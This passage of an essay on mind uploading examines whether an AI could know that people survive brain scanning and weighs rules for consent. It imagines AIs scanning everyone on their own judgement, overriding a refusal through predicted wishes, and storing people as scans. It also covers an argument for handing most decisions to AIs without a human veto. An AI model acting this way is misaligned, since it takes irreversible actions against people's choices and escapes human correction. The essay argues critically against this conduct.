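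### Why an upload's word is no test

We would still learn something from living with uploads. Suppose Anna's brother wants to know whether she survived her scan, and considers four hypotheses. He thinks an accurate upload would certainly pass all his tests, and an inaccurate one would have a one in ten chance of passing. The table shows how confident he might be in each hypothesis before and after the upload passes.

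| Hypothesis | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The upload is conscious and is Anna | 40% | 49% |
| The upload is conscious but is someone new | 25% | 30% |
| The upload behaves like Anna but experiences nothing | 15% | 18% |
| The scan was inaccurate, and the upload thinks or behaves differently | 20% | 2% |

He gets the new figures from Bayes's rule, by multiplying each old figure by the chance of a pass on that hypothesis and dividing by the sum of these products, 0.82. He has almost ruled out a bad scan, since an inaccurate upload might have forgotten a childhood holiday or complained that something felt wrong. The LessWrong post's author had worried that only Anna could detect a subtle fault and that she would no longer be there to do it, but came to accept that the upload would probably notice, because it would have her memories for comparison.

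The first three hypotheses all predict the same behaviour. An accurate emulation says it is still Anna because her brain would have produced the same statement, and it would say so whether it was Anna, was someone new, or felt nothing at all. The odds between these hypotheses therefore stay at 8 to 5 to 3, and her brother can never become more than 50 per cent confident that she survived, however many tests the upload passes. A million contented uploads would not raise that limit, although a society might easily mistake them for evidence that people survive the procedure.

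We believe that someone who wakes up is the person who went to bed last night because the same living brain and body are still there, and the main theories of identity agree that this is survival. We don't rely on the person's word, which wouldn't prove it.

Relying on uploads' testimony could also do harm. Another participant imagined starting with an upload that says it is conscious and simplifying its program step by step until only a tiny program that prints "I'm conscious" remains. Consciousness has presumably gone by then, but nothing in the output showed when it went. A defender of uploading replied that the tiny program has lost all ability to examine itself, and that scanning a brain is a single step whose before and after are easy to compare. That is a reasonable defence of the scan, but an AI that wanted to fit more people into its computers would have a reason to keep simplifying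 them afterwards. If it checked each change by asking the uploads how they felt, it would select programs that gave the right answer, whether or not they were conscious.

Researchers can also test theories of consciousness on living people, for instance by trying to predict who is aware under anaesthetic, and a successful theory might have implications for emulations. This evidence would be indirect, because a functionalist theory and a biological one could agree about every living brain and disagree only about computers. The post proposed ruling out destructive uploading and first developing brain-machine connections, so that a living person could experience their own emulation from the inside. This proposal has much the same difficulty as Schneider's Chip Test, because the emulation would send the same signals to the person's brain whether or not it felt anything.

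It is harder to think of an experiment that could show whether a conscious upload is Anna or someone new. If Parfit is right, there is nothing left to find out. People who disagree with him must rely mainly on arguments. An AI that assumed the pattern view would therefore give Anna the same advice whether the view was true or false, so its advice, however sincere, would not be evidence about whether she would survive.

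### Waiting until we understand philosophy

If experiments cannot settle the question, an AI has to rely on philosophical reasoning, and nobody has a dependable way to check that. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, thinks this is a problem for advanced AI in general. A good long-term future, he argues, depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He lists five ways this could happen:

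1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.
2. People solve "metaphilosophy", which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or uses simulated people to do the philosophy.
4. Everyone agrees to stop technological progress some time after AI arrives, and people spend thousands or millions of years on the questions.
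5. AIs remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from their users, and enough users care about getting the answers right.

Dai expects something to go wrong on each of these routes, because companies compete, governments fail to coordinate, and people's values are easy to corrupt. For uploading, the first route could take a very long time, since philosophers' opinions barely moved between 2009 and 2020. The third has a different drawback, because simulated people asked whether a person can survive as a simulation would have a strong interest in the answer.

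In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said he was most hopeful about corrigible AI, which could help people solve metaphilosophy. Dai replied that companies competing for customers would build AIs that did what users wanted, so ordinary users would also have to care about philosophy and avoid risks. He also feared that an AI could corrupt people's values just by asking them questions. He expected AI to speed up technology more than philosophy, because customers pay more for technical ability. Shah thought the gap might shrink instead, because humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves AI more room to improve on them. He called the intuitions behind this extremely fragile and probably wrong.

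This disagreement matters for uploading because building a scanner is a technical problem, but knowing whether to step into it is partly a philosophical one. Suppose scanners would take a century to build without AI. If AI made engineers ten times faster but didn't help philosophers, the scanners would be ready in ten years, and philosophers would probably still be about as divided as they are now.

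In a later exchange, Dai said he would prefer to pause AI until someone has clearly solved metaphilosophy. He expected the pause to last at least several decades. People could then build an assistant exceptionally good at philosophy to work on the remaining problems. His opponent wanted to use uploads to get through the dangerous period instead. Dai thought uploading a few carefully chosen people might be acceptable but was a lot scarier, partly because power might corrupt them. His opponent doubted that anyone could solve metaphilosophy, and thought a very long pause would become harder to enforce as computing got cheaper.

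In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says we need to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole path in advance. He works for the AI company Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on, and that an AI that is unsure about a question can often just ask us. He thinks a philosophical mistake is existentially harmful only if it leads us permanently down the wrong path.

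By that standard, destructively scanning everyone is about as bad a mistake as an AI could make. But the same standard suggests that preventing it may not require a pause on AI. An AI could leave the question of personal identity open for centuries and still cure diseases, as long as it left healthy people's brains alone.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that anyone who wants to hold back superintelligent AI has to take those deaths into account. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it works, they have 1,400, which is roughly how long people would live if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Let x be the chance that launching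 it kills everyone at once. Launching then increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent. The model leaves out a great deal, including future generations. When Bostrom adds safety research that reduces the risk over time, some delay often becomes worthwhile, but usually only a few years.

Others reach similar conclusions with lower estimates of the danger. Matthew Barnett puts the risk of human extinction from AI this century at 10 to 20 per cent. He argues that without advanced AI, most people alive today will probably die and leave the next generation a much poorer world, and that a global pause would barely reduce the risk. Another commenter asked whether most people would accept a 20 per cent chance of dying within five years for an 80 per cent chance of a much longer life, and guessed that half or more might refuse. In *Full speed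 ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for going faster "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he would be among the first to benefit from a cure for ageing.

Bostrom mentions uploading only as a more radical possibility that his argument does not depend on, and the argument is weaker when applied to uploading. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would save a patient on any theory of identity, but someone who dies while the world is deciding about uploading has missed a chance of survival only if people survive being uploaded. Good preservation would also make waiting much less harmful, because technicians could preserve the dying person's brain and scan it after the decision. If people do survive uploading, that person would lose time but not their life, and if they don't, an earlier scan would not have saved them.

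An AI that could scan the whole population could presumably also preserve the brains of dying people, so it would have little reason to hurry healthy people into the scanner. At present nobody could preserve the brains of the 170,000 people who die each day, most of whose deaths are unplanned. Preservation also comes too late for someone whose dementia has already destroyed their memories.

### One decision for 8 billion people

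If an AI is 95 per cent sure that uploading preserves people and decides to upload all 8 billion of us, the expected loss is 400 million lives. An operation with an independent one in twenty chance of killing each patient would have the same expected loss if everyone had it. But the operation would almost certainly kill about 400 million people and leave 7.6 billion alive, while uploading would kill either nobody or everybody, because a theory of identity that makes the scan fatal for one person makes it fatal for everyone.

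Anna's own risk is one in twenty in both cases, so she has no selfish reason to prefer either. The cases differ in what happens after a failure. Survivors of the operation could look after the orphans and stop anyone else from having it. If the AI was wrong about identity, 8 billion new people would inherit the world without knowing that anything had gone wrong, and if it was wrong about consciousness, nobody would be left.

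If each person decides for themselves and half refuse, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing 4 billion people instead of 8 billion, and the expected loss falls to 200 million. Those who accept still live or die together, because their separate choices don't affect whether the theory is true. If uploading works, the 4 billion who refused will have gone without it, but they could still change their minds later, which a person killed by the scan could not do. Some would remain biological and others might hold out for gradual replacement, so a single mistake about scanning could not kill everyone.

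One critic of Bostrom's model had a similar reaction to its 97 per cent figure. The critic thought that killing 97 per cent of people to benefit the other 3 per cent would be horrible, but that Bostrom's gamble would be worse.

Making the AI less confident would not necessarily make it more careful. An AI that used Anna's figures to maximise everyone's expected years would upload the whole population on a 5 per cent chance of survival, because 5 per cent of 1,000 years is 50 years, which is more than 40. Readers who expected a friendly AI to be cautious assumed it would avoid large risks as well as recognise them. The AI would need another reason to hold back, such as the value of keeping the choice open or a rule against irreversible steps without each person's agreement.

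The AI's 95 per cent confidence that a copy is the person is also a philosophical judgement. Most philosophers who answered the PhilPapers question do not share it, so the AI would need an argument those philosophers had missed or rejected. If only 60 per cent confidence were justified, the expected loss would be 3.2 billion lives. When individuals make such mistakes, some are too confident and others too doubtful, but an AI deciding for everyone would make the same mistake for all 8 billion people.

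### Stored scans in place of living people

An AI could also destroy people's bodies, keep scans of their brains, and conclude that it had spared them. This possibility came up in comments on a 2024 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI. MIRI wants policymakers to understand that building misaligned AI smarter than humans "will kill everyone, including their children". Barnett defended going ahead in response to the same post.

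Some commenters thought MIRI could not defend the word "everyone". They argued that even an AI with alien goals might leave people alive, since doing so would take few resources and the AI might care about them very slightly or gain something from keeping them. One commenter replied that most reasonable people would find the distinction pointless if it meant only that some humans might persist as brain scans, open to any cruelty. Others answered that the sceptics had a much better outcome in mind, in which living humans had decent lives and a solar system or two.

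Another participant suggested that the two sides were picturing different outcomes. When people close to MIRI concede that an AI might not kill everyone, they tend to imagine it storing brain states on a hard drive to trade with aliens. The sceptics tend to imagine that many people die in a violent takeover and the rest live fairly normal lives under surveillance. The participant thought an average person would be much more alarmed by the hard drive scenario, "and not necessarily for bad reasons".

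Whether the AI with the hard drive has killed everyone depends on which theory of identity is correct. On the biological view it has, and running the scans later would not bring anyone back. On the pattern view, the people on the drive may be more like patients under deep anaesthetic, who could still wake up. Even then, a stored scan that nobody runs has no experiences, and a person who never wakes up has lost as much as one who has died.

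The same participant argued that an AI with the resources of many galaxies would save almost nothing by storing people instead of letting them live, and that if it cared enough to keep the scans, it should care enough to keep the bodies too, especially when people so clearly want it to. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would choose storage to save resources. But a well-meaning AI might still choose it if its makers had told it to keep everyone safe and it was certain of the pattern view. It might consider a person safer as several copies in a vault than in one body that could die in an accident.

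### Where an AI would get its view of identity

An AI can have a theory of identity that nobody programmed into it. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including philosophy, science fiction and arguments about uploading, and developers then train them further to answer in ways the developers prefer.

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, compared a language model's philosophical answers with those of people, although on a different subject. More than 500 physicists and philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", about whether science describes the world as it really is. The researchers had the model impersonate each participant, based on what they knew of that person's background and beliefs, and respond to the same statements. On average, the model's answers differed from the humans' by a few per cent.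 They slightly less often favoured the view that science reveals reality, and the opinions they expressed were significantly more coherent.

The experiment shows that a model can imitate the spread of opinion in a group, and it could presumably impersonate both Moravec and Olson on uploading. It doesn't show which of them the model would agree with if it had to decide whether to scan someone. The extra coherence could be a problem because some philosophers support the psychological view without accepting that the teletransporter's passenger survives. If models are also more coherent than people about identity, an AI that adopted the psychological view might conclude that the person survives scanning and go ahead with it. Consistency is usually good, but reluctance to accept what a theory implies can be a sign that something is wrong with the theory.

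Developers' later training could also distort an AI's view. *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence* argues that training an AI to serve people may suppress reasoning that would make it doubt whether it should. The AI might adopt whatever theory of ethics raised the fewest doubts, or learn to hide its doubts. Similarly, a company that sold uploads could distort its model's view of identity by rewarding it for reassuring customers. One commenter suggested having one system do philosophical research and others act for people or follow instructions. This might protect the research from commercial pressure, but systems trained on the same writing could still share a mistake.

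Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do philosophy as humans do, but worries more about whether they will be disposed to. He thinks much of philosophy consists of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases, and that there may be no objectively correct way to do this, only ways that particular people would endorse. "Survival" could be such a concept, since people developed it for lives in which body and memory stay together. An AI might know exactly how Anna would extend the concept to uploading and still apply its own version. That version could easily be the pattern view, because engineers routinely stop, copy and restart AI systems, and an AI has no living body to lose.

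## An AI asked to work out what people would want

An AI can be told to use Anna's idea of survival instead of its own, but she may not have a settled one. Suppose she turns down the clinic's offer today, but the AI predicts that she would accept it after ten years of careful thought. The AI then has to choose between her current answer and the one it predicts.

### Fred and the diamond

The best-known proposal for acting on people's considered wishes is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

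To find a person's volition, the AI models their mind and predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and better, were more like the person they wish they were, and had matured in the company of other people. The third change matters when people have motives they disown. If Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, the AI might find that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition.

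Yudkowsky names three difficulties. "Spread" is when the prediction gives many possible answers, and "muddle" is when a person's wishes contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, so the distance is short. If the distance were long, he would find his own predicted wish incomprehensible.

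If Anna refuses to upload only because she thinks the scan hurts, she is in Fred's position, and a single fact would change her mind. But if she refuses because she thinks she would die, the AI can't correct her unless it already knows whether she would. If Parfit is right, there is no such fact. The prediction then depends on where her thinking happens to lead, which Yudkowsky would call spread. She might come across the gradual-replacement argument first and start to expect survival, or the branch-line argument first and become more certain that the scanner kills.

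He would give Fred box B partly because Fred would be pleased with it afterwards and disappointed with box A. An AI could apply the same test to Anna. If she refuses, she may regret it when she is old, whereas the upload would almost certainly be glad that the scan went ahead. But unless the upload is Anna, its gladness doesn't show that she would have no regrets. On the biological view, the test compares one woman's regret with another woman's satisfaction. The AI therefore has to settle whether Anna would survive as the upload before it can use the test.

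### When people's wishes diverge

Yudkowsky's AI looks for wishes on which humanity's extrapolated volitions agree, which is what "coherent" means, rather than carrying out each person's extrapolated wishes separately. The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Where wishes diverge, or nobody can predict them, the AI should leave the options open and wait for people to decide. If the process proves too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer instead of guessing.

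Preventing something should also require much less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By the same reasoning, an 80 per cent chance that wiser people would favour uploading is a poor reason to scan anyone, but the same chance that they would be appalled by it is a good reason to hold off.

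This rule would protect Anna well, but Yudkowsky has second thoughts about it in the same essay. He wants the AI to start by finding out what kind of system humanity would choose to live under, and he worries that a bias towards "no" could make a bad first design too hard to replace. He therefore treats the rule as one that extrapolated humanity might adopt later. He doesn't give the AI a bill of rights either. He expects people's extrapolated wishes to produce one, and says that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

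An extrapolated majority could therefore overrule Anna. Yudkowsky says something about humanity's future is bound to horrify us. One example he gives, without predicting it, is that "maybe everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not." As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the AI off. But a judge who saw eight billion contented uploads would be no better able than Anna's brother to tell whether anyone had survived.

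Yudkowsky has a stricter rule for human beings. We shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because we predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks a very powerful AI needs a different rule, because it could kill people if it granted every foolish wish. That is a good reason for the AI to turn down a dangerous request, but a much weaker reason to override a refusal like Anna's, since she is only asking the clinic to leave her alone.

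### Anna's wiser self

Philosophers have long debated similar theories about what is good for a person, which Rosati (1995) calls "Ideal Advisor" accounts. Roughly, something is good for you if a fully informed and perfectly rational version of you would want the actual you to pursue it. What the adviser would want for herself doesn't determine what is good for you, because she may not need what you need. For example, if you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts, but the adviser would already know.

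A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 compares these accounts with Yudkowsky's proposal. The accounts are meant to define a person's good, so they have to give a plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky's AI would use extrapolation only to find out what is good for people, and can tolerate some error. But an error is harder to tolerate when nobody can correct it, as with a mistaken decision to scan someone destructively.

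In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the whole approach is unworkable. crazy88 and a co-author set out four of his objections in their post. The objections are about well-being in general, and applying them to uploading is a further step.

Sobel first points out that a person has many possible advisers, because her outlook changes over time. An ideal version of Anna at forty, with young children, might advise against uploading, while an ideal version of her at eighty might recommend it. One proposal in the post, taken from Bostrom, is a parliament in which simulated versions of Anna vote and bargain. This produces an answer, but one that depends on which versions are included. Annas who had lived as uploads would probably vote differently from Annas who had stayed biological.

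Two of the objections concern experience. Sobel thinks we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave us unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubts that the adviser could then judge the remembered lives fairly from her new point of view, or that she would stay sane.

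Uploading makes this worse. To know what an upload's life is like, Anna's adviser would need to remember going to sleep in the clinic and waking up in a computer. She would learn from that memory whether the life is pleasant, but she would also become more confident that Anna would survive, even though the memory is no better evidence of survival than an upload's claim to have survived. The parliament avoids the amnesia because no member has to live every life, but this also means that no member can compare the lives from experience.

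The last objection is that the adviser might think the actual person would be better off dead. After a thousand years with a vastly better mind, she might see Anna's present life as we would see our own after severe brain damage. A defender can reply that the adviser would surely recommend raising Anna to her own level instead. But here that means scanning Anna, which on the biological view kills her, so the adviser would still be recommending her death.

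Rosati makes two further arguments, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. She says a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. To appreciate every possible life, the adviser needs emotional capacities the person may lack, so the adviser may come to care about different things. Norlin compares the person to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants her to. Anna cares about holding her children, and she may be just as unmoved by the wishes of an adviser who no longer needs arms.

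Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. Someone who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity might have no character of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati has shown only that the adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to accounts that require full information, and that she might accept one that required the adviser to know only what the person was capable of knowing. Anna's adviser would then still be recognisably a forty-year-old mother, but one who had read the arguments and spoken to some uploads.

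Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want is limited by what that self could reliably convey to me. If an AI thinks Anna would accept uploading after reflection, it can give her the reasons and let her reflect. If they convince her, the prediction is unnecessary, provided that the AI explained the reasons rather than manipulating her. If they don't, the AI is claiming to know her considered view better than she does, after she has considered it and said no. The prediction is most useful for people who cannot consider reasons at all.

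### Handing decisions to a reflective AI

A more ambitious proposal would let AIs work out what is right, even when people would disagree with the answer. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs that think carefully about ethics and change their minds when they find good reasons. The blogger thinks such AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than we are, and quick enough to cope with very rapid change. Almost every past society did terrible things that it considered normal, and ours is probably no exception.

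Bentham's Bulldog doubts that AI advice would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice they find strange or inconvenient. On this view, giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

The essay sets conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims. They should be excellent philosophers, have stable preferences and remain open to revising their values. Before taking over most decisions, they should be far more intelligent than us and have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

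The obvious objection is that this takes power away from humans. Bentham's Bulldog replies that almost all future minds are likely to be digital, and that a world run by humans might deny them any say or even let them suffer on an enormous scale. We let elected representatives decide for us and don't let children vote, so perhaps democratic participation is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the loss of human political influence would be worth it if billions of digital beings benefited for every human who lost it.

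The essay also offers a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and the AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe. Most people care much more about what happens near home, so both sides could get most of what they want.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't discuss destructive uploading, so any verdict on Anna is an inference. The compromise seems to protect her, since her brain is in the solar system, but someone has to decide whether uploads count as human. If they do, they share control of the solar system, and because they are easy to copy, they might soon outvote everyone with a body. If they don't, Anna loses her share of control when she enters the scanner. The essay's appeal to numbers is also risky. The essay argues that the numbers outweigh a loss of political influence, but an AI might use the same argument to outweigh Anna's refusal if the resources that keep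 her alive could support many digital minds.

The comparison with chess is weaker for uploading than for most decisions. We know that Carlsen plays better than a beginner because he wins, but no result would show that an AI had been right about survival. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could recognise good arguments, but most philosophers surveyed think uploading kills. An AI that argued for survival would therefore have to impress many people who thought its conclusion was wrong.

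Two of the essay's safeguards also work less well here. Requiring leading AIs from different companies to agree would stop one company from imposing its own interests, but it wouldn't prevent an error that all the models shared. The essay also recommends making an early handover reversible through a legal process like a constitutional convention. Such a convention could return power to humans, but it couldn't revive anyone the scanner had killed in the meantime.

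Bentham's Bulldog approves of how Anthropic handles moral uncertainty in its published principles for its AI model, Claude. In the passage the essay quotes, Anthropic hopes Claude will follow the "true, universal ethics" if there is one. If there isn't, Claude should follow any consensus that would emerge as humanity's moral traditions developed in ways people endorsed, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea. If there is no such consensus either, Claude should follow the document's ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care for everyone affected, as people committed to those ideals would refine them.

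This passage is about which ethics Claude should aim at, but an AI with exactly the right ethics could still be wrong about whether a person survives uploading. The AI also needs to know what to do while both the ethics and the facts about survival are unsettled. A rule about irreversible acts would matter most during that period.

### A delegate that may itself be an upload

Some people who think about AI safety expect that the AI best able to represent you would be a copy of you. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), Wyeth starts from the case of a fast emulation of a person's brain, which would be more capable than she is but could share her aims almost perfectly. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original and would not want anyone to take her apart without her consent. The copy in the LessWrong dialogue, who begged B to let the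 AI kill him, is a fictional exception.

Wyeth also thinks any other way of building a smarter agent that shared a person's aims would be very difficult. An AI that learned Anna's wishes by watching her would need an increasingly detailed model of her, until the model was effectively an emulation. He therefore sees aligning an AI with someone as a slow way of uploading them. The AI would have to stay open to correction so that it did not kill her while its model of her was incomplete.

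GeneSmith, a LessWrong contributor, reaches a similar conclusion in *De-facto uploading*. An AI acting for you will often be unsure what you want, but asking you is slow compared with the speed at which it runs, so it will build a model of you to consult instead. What you want depends on your situation and your past, so a model that works in every situation must contain much of your memory. GeneSmith concludes that if we build a general AI that serves people's interests, "we just get brain uploading by default".

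This may be true of a perfect model, but a useful model could be far from perfect. Wyeth notes that the AI doesn't need to know how a person bends her wrist when flossing. A model could also predict Anna's choices without reaching them the way her brain does. By the standards of Zanichelli and colleagues, such a model could be a simulation, like the one trained on a diary. Wyeth's method comes closer to emulation because he would train the model on recordings from the person's brain as well as on her behaviour.

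If Anna's delegate is an emulation, it has a personal interest in whether people survive uploading. If they do, it has some claim to be Anna, with her property and children; otherwise it is someone new who remembers being her. Human judges have interests too, since they have living bodies and may be afraid of dying, but their own identity doesn't depend on the answer.

A faithful copy would also start with its original's opinions, so its view of uploading would not be independent. Wyeth says that he cares about his future selves roughly equally whatever they run on, so an emulation of him would probably approve of uploading him. An emulation of Olson would start out thinking that Olson was an animal and that it was somebody else. Wyeth expects emulations to drift somewhat from their original opinions over time unless someone prevents it, and a commenter on his post thinks that a copy running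 much faster than a human would diverge quickly.

The AI could avoid giving its delegate a personal interest by using a model with no experiences. Yudkowsky prefers this because a detailed enough simulation might be a person. But to use only models without experiences, the AI must know which simulations are conscious, which is one of the disputed questions about uploads. Yudkowsky worries that this restriction could distort or block the AI's prediction of what people would decide about that question.

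It would be safer not to ask the delegate whether Anna would survive. Anna could say now whether she would want to be scanned if the upload would be her, and whether she would want it if the upload would be someone new with her memories. The delegate would then only have to report her answers. If she said no to both because she did not want to live in a computer, or yes to both because she agreed with Parfit, nobody would have to decide whether the upload would be her. If her answers differed, someone would still have to judge how likely she was to survive, but that person would not have to be a copy of her.

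### What medicine does when a patient cannot answer

Doctors already make decisions for people who can't speak for themselves, though this is only an analogy for uploading. When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, doctors often ask a close relative, known as a surrogate, what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them as surrogate or had discussed the subject with them.

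In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues proposed using AI to improve on this. A language model trained on material such as a patient's emails, social media posts and past treatment decisions would estimate what that patient would choose. It would be a modest version of the model GeneSmith describes.

Researchers can test a predictor of this kind by comparing its predictions with the answers of patients who are awake. They could test predictions about whether someone would accept uploading in the same way. But they could not test Yudkowsky's kind of prediction, which is about what a person would say if they knew far more and had thought for far longer. Medicine has no record of success with such predictions, and a patient's emails are more likely to show her views on hospitals than her views on personal identity.

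A prediction that someone would want something is also less reliable when few people want it. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 unconscious patients would have accepted a scan, about the share interested in cryopreservation in the surveys. Suppose too that relatives are right 68 per cent of the time, both about patients who would accept and about those who would refuse. They will say yes for 136 of the 200, but also for 256 of the other 800. Only 136 of those 392 patients, or about 35 per cent, would have agreed. A predictor would have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time for its "yes" to be more likely right than wrong.

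### Four rules for three people

An AI could follow any of four rules about who gets scanned. It could decide for everyone, act on each person's extrapolated wishes, or advise people and let them choose. Or it could do nothing irreversible to anyone without standing consent, which is permission the person gave earlier and could have withdrawn but hasn't. The table applies the rules to three people. Anna is healthy and refuses. Clara is dying and unconscious, and has left no instructions. Max is a healthy six-year-old.

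| Rule | Anna | Clara | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI decides for everyone | Scanned if the AI thinks people survive | Scanned if the AI thinks people survive | Scanned if the AI thinks people survive |
| The AI acts on extrapolated wishes | Scanned if she would accept after reflection | Depends on a prediction nobody can check | Depends on which adult he would become |
| The AI advises and the person decides | Left alone | Someone else must decide | His parents decide, or he waits |
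| Nothing irreversible without standing consent | Left alone | Dies without a scan | Grows up and decides |

An AI would be justified in scanning Anna against her will only if it were right that she would change her mind and that she would survive. If it puts the chance that she would change her mind at 90 per cent and the chance that she would survive at 60 per cent, and the two are independent, the chance of both is only 54 per cent. However high that chance, she has a claim to decide what happens to her own body. Leaving her alone is also less of a loss than it seems, because she can still change her mind as long as she lives and the offer stays open.

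The choice between the last two rules matters if Anna starts to waver. An adviser that needs her agreement only on the day has a reason to ask when she is easiest to persuade. Standing consent would have to last for months, as the effect of any persuasion faded. But the stricter rule covers only what the AI does to Anna directly, so it would not stop an AI from changing her circumstances as CelestAI did.

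Clara is the hardest case for the standing-consent rule, because her death is irreversible too. Doctors treat unconscious people in emergencies without permission, on the assumption that nearly everyone would want to be saved. Nobody can assume the same about uploading, because only a minority of people show interest even in cryopreservation. But if captivity is unlikely, Clara has almost nothing to lose, so even a weak prediction that she would have accepted might justify uploading her.

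One compromise would be to preserve Clara's brain, if her family agreed, and decide about scanning later. But she could never give her own consent, because asking her would require scanning her brain and running the upload, and then the upload would answer. People would still have to guess what she would want, though perhaps with better evidence about what uploads' lives were like. It would be better for the AI to ask people the two questions about survival while they were well, so that fewer ended up in Clara's position.

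Extrapolation is least helpful for Max, because the adult who results, whether in a body or as an upload, may be glad of the choice that produced him. Yudkowsky sees a similar problem with infants, who may have no wish to become adults. He suggests that future people might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become. That suits Max, who would lose little by waiting twelve years but almost a whole life if a scan killed him.

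If Max were dying, he could not wait, and he would be too young to give standing consent. His parents would have to decide for him, as parents usually do in medicine. But an AI that wanted to upload him would need to persuade only two frightened people, who would not be scanned themselves.
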